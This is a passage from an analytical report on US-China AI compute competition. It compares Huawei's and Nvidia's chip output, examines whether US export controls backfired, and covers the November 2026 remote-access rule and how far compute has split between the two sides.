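Nvidia's 5.9 million chips amount to 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's output is about 3.8% of Nvidia's in computing power. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and each is nearly seven times as powerful on average. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range most favorable to Huawei, the figure would be only 6%.

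The 950PR accounts for the largest part of Huawei's total in H100-equivalents, a measure that doesn't account for the chip's slow memory. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's 1.5 million chips would equal between 5% and 6% of Nvidia's output. That is slightly higher than Huawei's share of computing power, mainly because the 910C and 950DT have a lot of bandwidth for their computing speed.

### If Huawei had only Chinese HBM

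Epoch AI also calculates what Huawei could produce with HBM from CXMT and XMC alone. This excludes the stockpile, smuggled memory and the 950PR, leaving only the 240,000 chips in the third row of the table. Nvidia's lead then grows from about 25 to nearly 200 times.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, counting only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7× | 9× |
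| Total compute (the product of the two) | About 200× | About 100× |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71× | 32× |

In 2028, Huawei would produce just under 1 million H100-equivalents and Nvidia nearly 100 million. Huawei's share would be about 1%, up from about 0.5% in 2026.

A summary in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives Huawei's share as 4% in 2026, counting chips with memory from any source, and 1% in 2028, counting only chips with Chinese HBM. Because the two figures count different chips, they don't show that Huawei's share will fall by three-quarters. The summary describes the 2028 case as Huawei without foreign memory, but Huawei could still make chips with Chinese LPDDR. If the 950PR's memory is Chinese, Huawei can make about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 without foreign memory, or 2.2% of Nvidia's output.

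### The limit begins to shift from memory to performance

By 2028, the weaker performance of Huawei's chips would limit the compute it can produce almost as much as the shortage of HBM. If Huawei had as much usable HBM as Nvidia, it could produce more than a third of Nvidia's compute in 2026 but only about a ninth in 2028. CXMT would be making far more HBM by 2028, but Nvidia would be selling mostly Rubin Ultra chips, which do much more arithmetic for each gigabyte of memory.

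Huawei could respond by putting less memory in each chip, so the same supply would be enough for more chips. But it would then need more logic dies per gigabyte of memory, and SMIC's wafer capacity could become the limit again.

The forecast for 2028 also depends on how much memory Nvidia puts in each chip. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes for each Rubin Ultra, although early reports said 1 terabyte and later ones have gone as low as 192 gigabytes. Nvidia's share of the world's HBM is fixed in the model, so with four times as much memory in each chip, Nvidia could make only about a quarter as many, and its lead would be closer to 25-fold than 100-fold. Nvidia is unlikely to use that much while memory is scarce, but the example shows how uncertain the 100-fold figure is.

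Smuggling would not close the gap either. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese suppliers. Huawei would spend more than $40 billion, even at $15 per gigabyte, and still produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

Epoch AI's scenario for 2030 is deliberately optimistic about Chinese memory. It assumes that Chinese companies will be able to process 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year, well above one estimate of 1.4 million, and will use 30% of them for HBM. That would be 600,000 HBM wafers a month, about 18 times the capacity expected at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, or 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. The calculation is very rough because it relies on guesses about the Ascend 980, for which Huawei has published no specifications.

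### How reliable the estimates are

Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million chips matches the number Huawei expects to ship in 2026, according to the Wall Street Journal. The match offers only limited support, because half of that total comes from another press report, about Huawei's plan to ship 750,000 950PRs, and both reports describe what the company intends. Several sources agree closely on 2025, for which Epoch AI estimates 800,000 Ascend chips, Patel and colleagues 805,000 and the market research firm IDC about 812,000.

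The figure for Chinese HBM in 2026 looks too high. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the chip, so CXMT would have had to start the wafers for 2026's chips by about the end of July. The more recent reports suggest it was making little more than samples then. But CXMT may be making custom memory for Huawei that those reports missed. Wang and colleagues expect the two companies to use a design that does not follow the industry standard.

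This uncertainty affects the 4% figure much less than the 200-fold gap. If Huawei received no Chinese HBM in 2026, its total output would fall from 880,000 to about 760,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3% of Nvidia's. In the case that counts only Chinese HBM, its output would fall to zero.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis predicted that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. If Huawei got 75% of them, as Epoch AI assumes, and 80% of packages worked, that would be enough for 300,000 950DTs. This is fairly close to Epoch AI's forecast of 240,000, although both forecasts now look optimistic.

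Patel and colleagues also predicted that, without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than 1 million Ascends in 2026. They seem to have been right about how scarce HBM would be, but they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models, and Huawei then designed a chip around it. Forecasts that treat HBM as a fixed limit on the number of chips could be wrong for the same reason, though chips with slower memory are less useful.

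### All Chinese and all American designers

Huawei and Nvidia each have domestic competitors. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* cites IDC figures showing that Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million AI accelerator cards in 2025. Huawei shipped about half of them, T-Head 265,000, and Kunlunxin and Cambricon 116,000 each. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese-designed compute higher, at about 80%, presumably because many of the other cards are less powerful. Depending on which figure is closer to Huawei's share in 2026, all Chinese designers together would produce between 1.1 and 1.8 million H100-equivalents that year.

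The American total is also larger than Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google's own chips provided almost 4 million H100-equivalents, about a fifth of the world's AI compute at the time. Nvidia's share was therefore at most about 80%. If that holds for 2026, American designers would produce at least 29 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia uses 52% of the world's HBM in 2026. If other American companies used all the rest just as productively, the total would reach an upper limit of about 44 million.

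The two ranges imply that China's output would be between 2.5% and 6% of America's. The 4% ratio of Huawei to Nvidia is near the middle of that range, so including the other companies barely changes the ratio.

### Compute made in China and compute available to Chinese companies

Chinese companies have access to much more compute than China's chip designers produce in a year. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that they have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is about 14% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents Epoch AI counted worldwide. Epoch AI's count must predate most of 2026's production, since Nvidia's output for that year alone exceeds it.

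The 14% measures a stock, which includes foreign chips and chips from earlier years, while the 4% measures one year's production. Domestic chips and compute rented through the cloud make up most of the stock, and legally imported and smuggled chips add a smaller but significant amount. In 2025, Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million cards in China, according to The Decoder, more than all Chinese designers combined.

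Many of the Ascend chips counted as domestic contain foreign dies and memory. These chips will keep working if foreign companies stop selling to China, but Huawei could not replace all of them using parts from Chinese suppliers. Rented compute is less secure, since the owner of a foreign data centre can cut off a Chinese customer at any time.

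## Whether the controls caused China's chip build-out

American restrictions probably made China build its AI chip industry faster, but the Chinese government had begun the effort long before the October 2022 controls. Critics argue that the controls defeat their own purpose because Chinese customers who cannot buy Nvidia's chips buy Huawei's instead. They have good evidence that the controls increased demand for Chinese chips, but much weaker evidence that the controls led China to make more of them.

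### The backfire argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Without the controls, Chinese companies would have kept buying Nvidia's chips.
2. The controls moved their orders, and their money, to Huawei and other Chinese designers.
3. With that money and those customers, Chinese chips improved sooner than they otherwise would have.
4. As Chinese chips improve, the United States loses the power that comes from withholding its own.

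The best-known advocate of this view is Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026. He said that year that American export policy had "already largely backfired", according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. In April he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

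Nvidia had billions of dollars to gain from looser rules, but people who don't sell chips make similar arguments. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, accepts that the controls bought time but says they also produced a separate Chinese ecosystem. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, describes the controls as "inadvertently catalyzing" a more urgent push for independence. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* adds that lost sales shrink the research budgets of Nvidia, ASML and their suppliers. If so, the controls could narrow the American lead both by speeding up China's chip development and by slowing research at the companies that support that lead.

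### What Beijing had decided before 2022

The main reply is that Beijing would have built up its chip industry anyway. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, argues that China's leaders settled on independence more than a decade ago and have pursued two tracks: they build up their own industry while Chinese companies use the best American chips they can get. On this view, selling China more chips helps the second track without slowing the first, because Chinese leaders know that Washington could cut them off at any time, even if it pauses the restrictions.

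The dates mostly support Bresnick. The first Big Fund, the Made in China 2025 targets, Huawei's CANN software and the chip start-up Biren all appeared between 2014 and 2019, before the United States imposed general restrictions on AI chips.

The memory maker CXMT is perhaps the best evidence of what China does without controls on finished chips. Chinese companies could freely buy ordinary DRAM from South Korea and the United States, yet Hefei's government backed CXMT through almost a decade of losses. So Chinese officials will fund a domestic supplier even when companies can buy foreign chips freely. CXMT also took a long time to win significant market share, which suggests that a Chinese AI chip industry would have grown more slowly if its customers had been free to buy from Nvidia.

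Some defenders of the controls say that two earlier American actions had already convinced China to build its own chips. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment that had broken a settlement over illegal exports to Iran and North Korea. ZTE had to stop its main operations within weeks, and it recovered only because the Trump administration lifted the ban that July. The department then added Huawei to its Entity List in 2019 and SMIC in 2020. After that, any Chinese technology company could see that it might suddenly lose its American parts.

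This is probably right about Huawei, which had no choice, but less convincing for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which kept buying Nvidia chips for years. The bans on ZTE and Huawei were also American restrictions, so they support the broader claim that American restrictions caused the build-out, even though they weaken the claim that the October 2022 package did.

### Spending and sales before and after 2022

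State funding was already growing before 2022 and grew somewhat faster afterwards. The second Big Fund was 47% larger than the first, and the third was 69% larger than the second. With another 47% increase, the third fund would have had about 300 billion yuan instead of 344 billion, so the 2022 controls could account for only about 45 billion yuan ($6 billion) of it. But two funds are weak evidence of a trend, and the second came after the ZTE ban, so its size may already reflect American pressure.

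Sales of Chinese chips have changed much more. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are among the buyers. Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls (*Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026). Bernstein puts Nvidia's share at 66% in 2024 and about 40% in 2025.

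Two years after the first controls, Nvidia still had about two-thirds of China's AI chip market, because it was selling slower chips that complied with the rules. Its share fell fastest in 2025 and 2026, after Washington banned one of those chips and Beijing began to turn Nvidia away. The 2022 controls alone therefore moved less demand to Huawei than a comparison of 2022 with 2026 suggests.

The global AI boom also makes the effect of the controls hard to isolate. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 controls, and demand for AI chips then soared around the world. Chinese designers would have sold more chips even without the controls. The market research firm TrendForce expected China's market for high-end AI chips to grow by more than 60% in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei expects its own AI chip revenue to grow about as fast.

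### What happened when Washington allowed the H20 and H200

The United States loosened its chip controls twice in 2025 and 2026, which partly tests the argument that the controls backfired. If Chinese companies bought Huawei's chips only because they couldn't get Nvidia's, they should have switched back.

The first case was the H20, which Nvidia had designed to sell in China under the 2023 rules. Washington banned it in April 2025 and let sales resume that summer. Chinese regulators then questioned Nvidia about possible hidden functions in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it.

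The H200 was a much better offer, with the same rated computing speed as the H100 and more and faster memory. Chinese designers have yet to match it. After a summit with Xi Jinping in late 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell it to approved customers in China. The chips had to travel from Taiwan through the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, each of which could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips.

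For months, almost no Nvidia H200 chips reached China. Tom's Hardware describes a stalemate in which American regulators required buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing told the same companies to keep Nvidia hardware in their overseas operations. In July 2026, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

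That month The Information reported that Beijing would let companies buy a limited number of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. Officials wanted the companies to run their finished models on Chinese chips. The first H200s arrived in August under case-by-case import licences, and each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026).

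Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two people who told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing had not approved large imports. Those chips would provide about two-thirds as much computing power as all the AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. If the figure is right, Beijing is giving up a great deal of compute to protect its own industry.

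But the figure may be too high. In late 2025 an eight-card H200 server cost roughly 2 million yuan on China's unofficial market, or about $37,000 per card. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 65,000 cards, and even at half the price only 130,000. Based on Kessler's testimony, large shipments before mid-July seem unlikely. Reuters also heard that several internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, which fits the lower numbers better.

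Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips. By the end of October, the unofficial price of an H200 server had tripled to more than 6 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker but comply with the export rules. At list prices, the orders are worth more than $35 billion, almost three times Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for the year. Each card costs about $11,700, nearly the same as Huawei's Ascend 950PR, and the three companies ordered four times as many cards as the number of 950PRs Huawei plans to make. Beijing could still block the deliveries, but the orders are strong evidence for the first step of the backfire argument.

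Huawei's orders did not fall. The company raised its prices and still could not make enough chips to meet demand. But H200s never arrived in large numbers, so the episode doesn't show how well Huawei would do against free competition from Nvidia.

Beijing's refusal shows that by 2026 an American offer to sell chips was not enough to restore China's dependence on them. Bresnick takes this as confirmation that Beijing had made up its mind long ago. A critic of the controls could answer that Beijing refused because four years of changing restrictions had taught it not to rely on American chips. The episode fits both explanations, since nobody can observe how Beijing would have responded to the same offer if it had never faced controls.

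### Why chip controls and tool controls have different effects

Controls on finished chips increase demand for Chinese alternatives, while controls on chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory limit how many of those alternatives China can make. People who say that the controls have backfired often treat the two kinds as one policy.

When output can't grow much, extra demand mostly pushes up prices. The price of the 950PR, for example, reportedly rose by about 20% after DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026. Higher prices give Huawei more money for research, but not memory or EUV machines. Manufacturing is also slow. Tom's Hardware reports a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months from the start of the wafer to the finished package, compared with about three for similar chips at TSMC.

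As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, more Nvidia sales would add to China's compute without reducing Huawei's output by much. They would put downward pressure on Huawei's prices and therefore on its research budget. Easing the controls on chipmaking tools and memory while keeping Nvidia out would probably help Huawei the most, because Huawei would have both the customers and the means to supply them.

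The tool controls and the ban on using TSMC also complicate the third step of the backfire argument. Huawei's chips would almost certainly be better today if it had kept its foreign suppliers, because it could order dies on TSMC's N3P process and buy current memory from SK Hynix, as Nvidia does. American restrictions have made Chinese-designed chips worse than they would otherwise be, while pushing more of their production into China. Whether the restrictions "improved Chinese chips" therefore depends on whether the phrase refers to chips designed in China or manufactured there.

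The argument is strongest for software, which needs no scarce machines or memory. DeepSeek optimised V4 for Huawei's Ascend chips and CANN software, and gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to the model. Alibaba's and Tencent's cloud services were offering V4 within hours of its release. Optimising models for CANN makes it easier for the next developer to use, and controls on chipmaking tools do not slow this work. Few Chinese developers would probably have made the effort if Nvidia's best chips had been freely available. CANN still has far fewer users than Nvidia's CUDA.

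Export controls on chipmaking tools can backfire by giving Chinese factories a reason to try Chinese machines. A factory that can buy from Applied Materials has little reason to risk its wafers on an unproven tool from Naura, a Chinese toolmaker. According to American Affairs, a US policy journal, Huawei is at the centre of a network of roughly 2,000 companies across the chip supply chain, and about 30 organisations in it are working on advanced lithography.

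The controls have not stopped SMIC from advancing. CSIS points out that the Entity List restrictions on Huawei and SMIC aimed to keep them from making chips more advanced than 10 nm, yet SMIC made a 7 nm processor for Huawei's Mate 60 phone in 2023. But Chinese toolmakers still have almost none of the world lithography market. In lithography, at least, the tool controls are reducing China's chip output now, while any benefit to its toolmakers is probably years away.

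### Studies of Chinese firms under restrictions

Several economists have tried to measure how Chinese companies respond when they lose access to American goods. Most use a method called difference-in-differences. They measure how the restricted companies changed, then subtract the change at similar unrestricted companies over the same period. This estimates the restriction's effect, provided that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

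The study most favourable to the backfire argument concerns an older and milder rule. In 2007 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of certain goods that could have military uses. It had proposed to cover 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared companies that had imported any of the 59 restricted products with companies that had imported only the 18 others. They found that, relative to the second group:

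- Imports of the restricted products from the United States fell by 89.5%.
- Companies spent 49% more on research and development (R&D).
- They filed 41% more patent applications.
- Their Chinese suppliers filed more than four times as many patent applications related to the restricted products.

The comparison is unusually good because officials had seriously considered restricting both groups of products. But they chose the 18 based on each product's military value and whether other countries sold it, so the two groups of importers may have differed in other ways. The rule was also much weaker than the 2022 controls. It covered sales for military use, and some trusted Chinese buyers could get advance approval. Patents are also a poor measure of success in lithography, where a company could file hundreds and still have no working machine.

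Research on whether the Entity List increased innovation in China has produced conflicting results. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* finds that restricted manufacturers raised their R&D intensity by about 17% the following year, partly because of government subsidies. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) also finds more patents and R&D among companies on China's stock markets. But *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025), which matches restricted companies with similar ones for 2015 to 2022, finds no increase in either R&D spending or intensity.

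*Technological Decoupling* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, World Bank, 2024) found that patents fell in number and quality at 182 restricted firms, in a sample of about 28,000 Chinese companies. The entire decline came from firms that had worked with American inventors, and firms that already held many patents had smaller declines. Firms in fields that supply technology to the restricted ones patented slightly more, which fits the larger response among suppliers after 2007.

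The effect on business is clearer. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (2026), by Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa of MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, compared 149 companies on the Entity List with similar companies that were not on it. On average, the listing reduced revenue by 58%, total assets by 36% and employment by 33%. Revenue was down 35% after one year and 82% after five, although the five-year figure covers only companies listed before 2020. The study found no significant effect on solvency, so the companies seem to have shrunk without going bankrupt. Revenue seemed to fall sooner in electronics and computing than in other industries.

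Falling revenue helps explain why the innovation studies disagree. R&D intensity usually means R&D spending divided by revenue, so it can rise just because revenue falls. Suppose a company's revenue drops by 35% and its R&D intensity rises by 17%. Its R&D spending is then 0.65 × 1.17 = 0.76 of what it was, a cut of about a quarter. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different samples. But a rise in R&D intensity alone is weak evidence that a company is doing more research.

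Albertson and colleagues' estimates could understate or overstate the harm. They needed at least three years of data after each listing, so they left out companies that closed or stopped reporting soon afterwards, which probably makes the harm look smaller. They also couldn't see whether a company had moved its business to a new firm not on the list, which would make the harm look larger.

The companies in the sample also had only about 640 employees on average before the listing, while Huawei has about 200,000 and strong state support. An average over such small companies is weak evidence about Huawei, which makes about half of China's AI chips.

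### What the evidence can establish

None of these studies can measure the effect of the chip controls that began in October 2022. The controls apply to the whole country, so there are no unaffected Chinese companies to compare with the affected ones. Researchers have to assume what would have happened without the controls, and the answer depends on what they assume.

If the United States had imposed no restrictions at all, even on ZTE and Huawei, China would probably have more compute and a smaller chip manufacturing industry. Huawei would still design AI chips, but TSMC would make them. SMIC would have fewer orders for its 7 nm process and less reason to make such advanced chips with DUV machines. The critics are therefore probably right that American policy sped up the growth of chip manufacturing in China.

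It is harder to say what would have happened if Washington had acted against Huawei in 2019 but never restricted AI chips in general. Huawei would still have needed SMIC, but Alibaba and ByteDance would have had much less reason to adapt their software to Ascend, and Huawei would have had fewer customers to pay for its next designs. The 2022 and 2023 controls probably sped up this part of the build-out by some years, but no data show how many.

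The H200 episode suggests that if Washington loosened the chip controls now, in December 2026, it would do little to slow Huawei, because Beijing decides how many Nvidia chips come in and Huawei already sells all it can make. That could change if Chinese factories made more chips than customers wanted at current prices. Huawei would then have to compete for buyers, and a ban on Nvidia's chips would protect its sales much more than it does today.

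## How far the world has split into two compute systems

Compute has split in two to the extent that each side's supply system can run without the other's. In late 2026, only the United States and its allies come close to that independence. They could do without Chinese chips, but China could replace only part of the American compute its developers use. AI models have barely split, since American cloud companies offer Chinese models to their customers.

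### What counts as a split

Suppose one side stopped all sales, rentals and services to the other. Could the other side still add compute and train new models two years later, and how much? The delay matters because installed machines and chips keep working for a while, which hides how much their owners depend on new supplies. One side here is the United States with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and the other is China. The test takes a different form at each layer of the industry:

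- Tools: could factories keep making advanced chips?
- Chips: could data-centre operators still buy enough new AI chips?
- Software: could developers still program their chips and design new ones?
- Data centres: could AI developers still find enough running chips to use?
- Models: could companies still get capable AI models?
- Customers: could suppliers still sell enough to pay for their next products?

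Bifurcation is different from trade decoupling, which is a fall in trade between two countries. Nvidia stopped shipping licensed chips to China in the autumn of 2026, but Chinese developers still depended on Nvidia chips, which they went on using in other countries to train models.

A split into two compute systems also differs from rivalry between suppliers. Nvidia and AMD compete, but TSMC makes chips for both, so an outage there would cut off both. Huawei also relied on TSMC when it sold 910Cs with TSMC dies.

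### Smuggled and rented chips

China is not self-sufficient in chipmaking tools, because SMIC's advanced production lines depend on imported machines. The American side needs few Chinese tools but does need Chinese minerals. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, sees China's dominance of critical minerals, especially rare earths, as a source of great leverage.

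China's output of AI chips is so small compared with Nvidia's that its developers look for American chips wherever they can, and some smuggle them. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 86,000 Nvidia H200s at the roughly $37,000 each that buyers paid on China's unofficial market in late 2025. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

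In July 2026 a White House official said that Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI developer, had used banned Nvidia chips to build its Kimi K3 model. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Both had an interest in the answer, since the official was defending US export controls and Nvidia would not want its chips linked to smuggling.

Renting was simpler and legal. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and it repeated that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore train a model in Malaysia on chips that US rules barred from export to China. ByteDance and Alibaba did so, according to 3DTested's *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access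 Nvidia GPUs*.

Chinese companies may also have bought chips outright for use abroad after Washington dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. In its May 2026 guidance, the bureau restated that such purchases need a licence but did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

The rentals will come to about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (Avdeev, 2026). The 2026 figure is larger than the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce that year. Garcia Herrero, citing the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts rented compute at 23% of China's total in 2026 and perhaps 32% in 2027. If the 1 million and 23% figures are both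 right, China's total in 2026 is about 4.3 million H100-equivalents, near the top of ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists three reasons American officials had to leave this route open: it gave Washington a view of what Chinese companies were doing, protected American cloud companies' market share, and left the United States with something to withhold later.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

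Washington began to withhold remote access to American compute after a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying such compute to Chinese customers. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies to the Entity List on 23 November, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*. It had released its new rule on remote access a week earlier.

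The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) regulates chip exports rather than the contracts for renting compute. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip abroad now needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The rule treats a company as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. It also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo.

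Compute is significant above a total processing performance of 12 million, Morrison Foerster explains. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so:

- 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP for one H100.
- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 760 H100s.

With newer chips, it takes fewer to reach the limit. A B300 performs 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 54,000. About 222 of them reach the limit, which is just over three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Garcia Herrero thinks the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

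An operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work over several sites, because the bureau adds up the compute in data centres that share work over a network. A Chinese developer could perhaps still rent small blocks of chips in data centres that aren't linked in this way. Those might be enough to run a finished model for users, but they would be poorly suited to large training runs.

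The rule is weaker for chips already abroad. Data centres that were serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", so the threat matters most to operators that want to buy more American chips. Morrison Foerster says some of the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier rentals are contestable.

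Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use, are exempt. ByteDance, whose apps depend on them, could keep much of its foreign compute this way. An operator may struggle to tell whether a customer is using rented chips to recommend videos or to train a language model.

The bureau also requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if no Chinese customer is involved, because it sees a high risk of diversion there. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt as long as the exporter reports the shipments, so Microsoft can equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

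Finally, the rule gives Chinese chip designers fewer ways to show a foreign foundry that an advanced chip is not restricted. This pushes more of their orders to SMIC, which is already short of advanced capacity.

### What Chinese developers stand to lose

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is probably the best single estimate of how a Chinese developer would do without overseas compute. But the forecast comes from unnamed sources, and Moonshot may find more compute in China or learn to train with less.

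Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but missed the date. One person told Reuters that the new rule could push the release into 2027, but that part of the delay came from American companies' safeguards against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Z.AI meanwhile released GLM-5.4, which builds on a model with 750 billion parameters and, the company says, performs as well as models three or four times as large. So a shortage of compute doesn't lead directly to weaker models.

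The data centres lose customers too. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of live data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has known Chinese owners or tenants. The share would be 63% if every unknown tenant were Chinese. Fifteen Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion, or 64%, of a loan to ByteDance that was reportedly for data centres in the region, in effect financing buildings full of American chips. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* that Malaysia alone attracted RM123.5 billion in data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026.

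The first signs of an effect are small. The Business Times reports that the price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that some Asian operators are trying to find American customers for their capacity. If they succeed, American competitors will use the chips that Chinese developers give up.

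### What Congress could add

The November rule depends on the bureau's power over exported goods, which doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment points out that a sale to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the buyer has a foreign parent, so the bureau has few ways to stop a Chinese company from renting compute there.

The Remote Access Security Act would give the bureau direct authority over foreigners' use of controlled technology through the internet or the cloud. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, but it is not yet law. Wen (2026) reports in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* that lawmakers are also trying to put several export control measures into the annual defence bill. Congress was still weighing stricter chip controls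 for that bill in early December.

### Software

Software is harder to take away than chips. PyTorch, which developers on both sides use, is open source, so anyone with a copy can keep using and changing it. If Nvidia withdrew CUDA, Chinese developers could run trained models with Huawei's CANN, as DeepSeek already does for some of its work. Training new models would be harder, because their experience and much of their code are tied to Nvidia. The American side would lose almost nothing if CANN disappeared.

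China's software position is weaker in chip design, where its engineers still use mostly foreign tools. If suppliers cut them off, they could probably keep using installed versions for some time, but they would miss the updates that new manufacturing processes require.

### Chinese models on American chips

Many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick (2026) count at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, that offer DeepSeek's latest model to customers. The American companies Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks also run Chinese models for their customers, and Nvidia helps companies run such models on its chips.

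If Chinese developers stopped publishing their models, American companies could keep the copies they had and switch to American models later, probably at a higher price. Chinese companies have plenty of capable domestic models, but some Chinese developers learn from American models through distillation and would miss them. Both sides could get by fairly well with their own models, though in practice they share models more than anything else.

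Feldgoise and colleagues see a contradiction in American policy. The Trump administration wants the world to use both American chips and American models, but every new data centre with American chips can also run Chinese models, which can earn their developers money and influence. Chinese developers, in turn, depend on American chips to reach many of their foreign users, because China can't make enough chips for its own companies, let alone for export.

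### Who buys from whom

Governments have gone further than companies in separating their purchases. China requires state-funded data centres to use domestic AI chips. US regulators have proposed banning federal purchases of products that contain chips from SMIC, CXMT or YMTC, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Implement Prohibition* (2026). Officials could extend the ban to other companies with ties to the Chinese, Russian, Iranian or North Korean governments.

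Private Chinese companies still buy American chips when they can. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered millions of Nvidia's weaker graphics cards in 2026. Nvidia could manage without these sales, as it already plans for no data-centre revenue from China. Foreign toolmakers would suffer more from losing the Chinese market, since Chinese customers provided more than a third of ASML's revenue in 2024. Huawei sells most of its AI chips in China and can't meet demand there, so it has little need of foreign customers for now.

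### Competition in other countries

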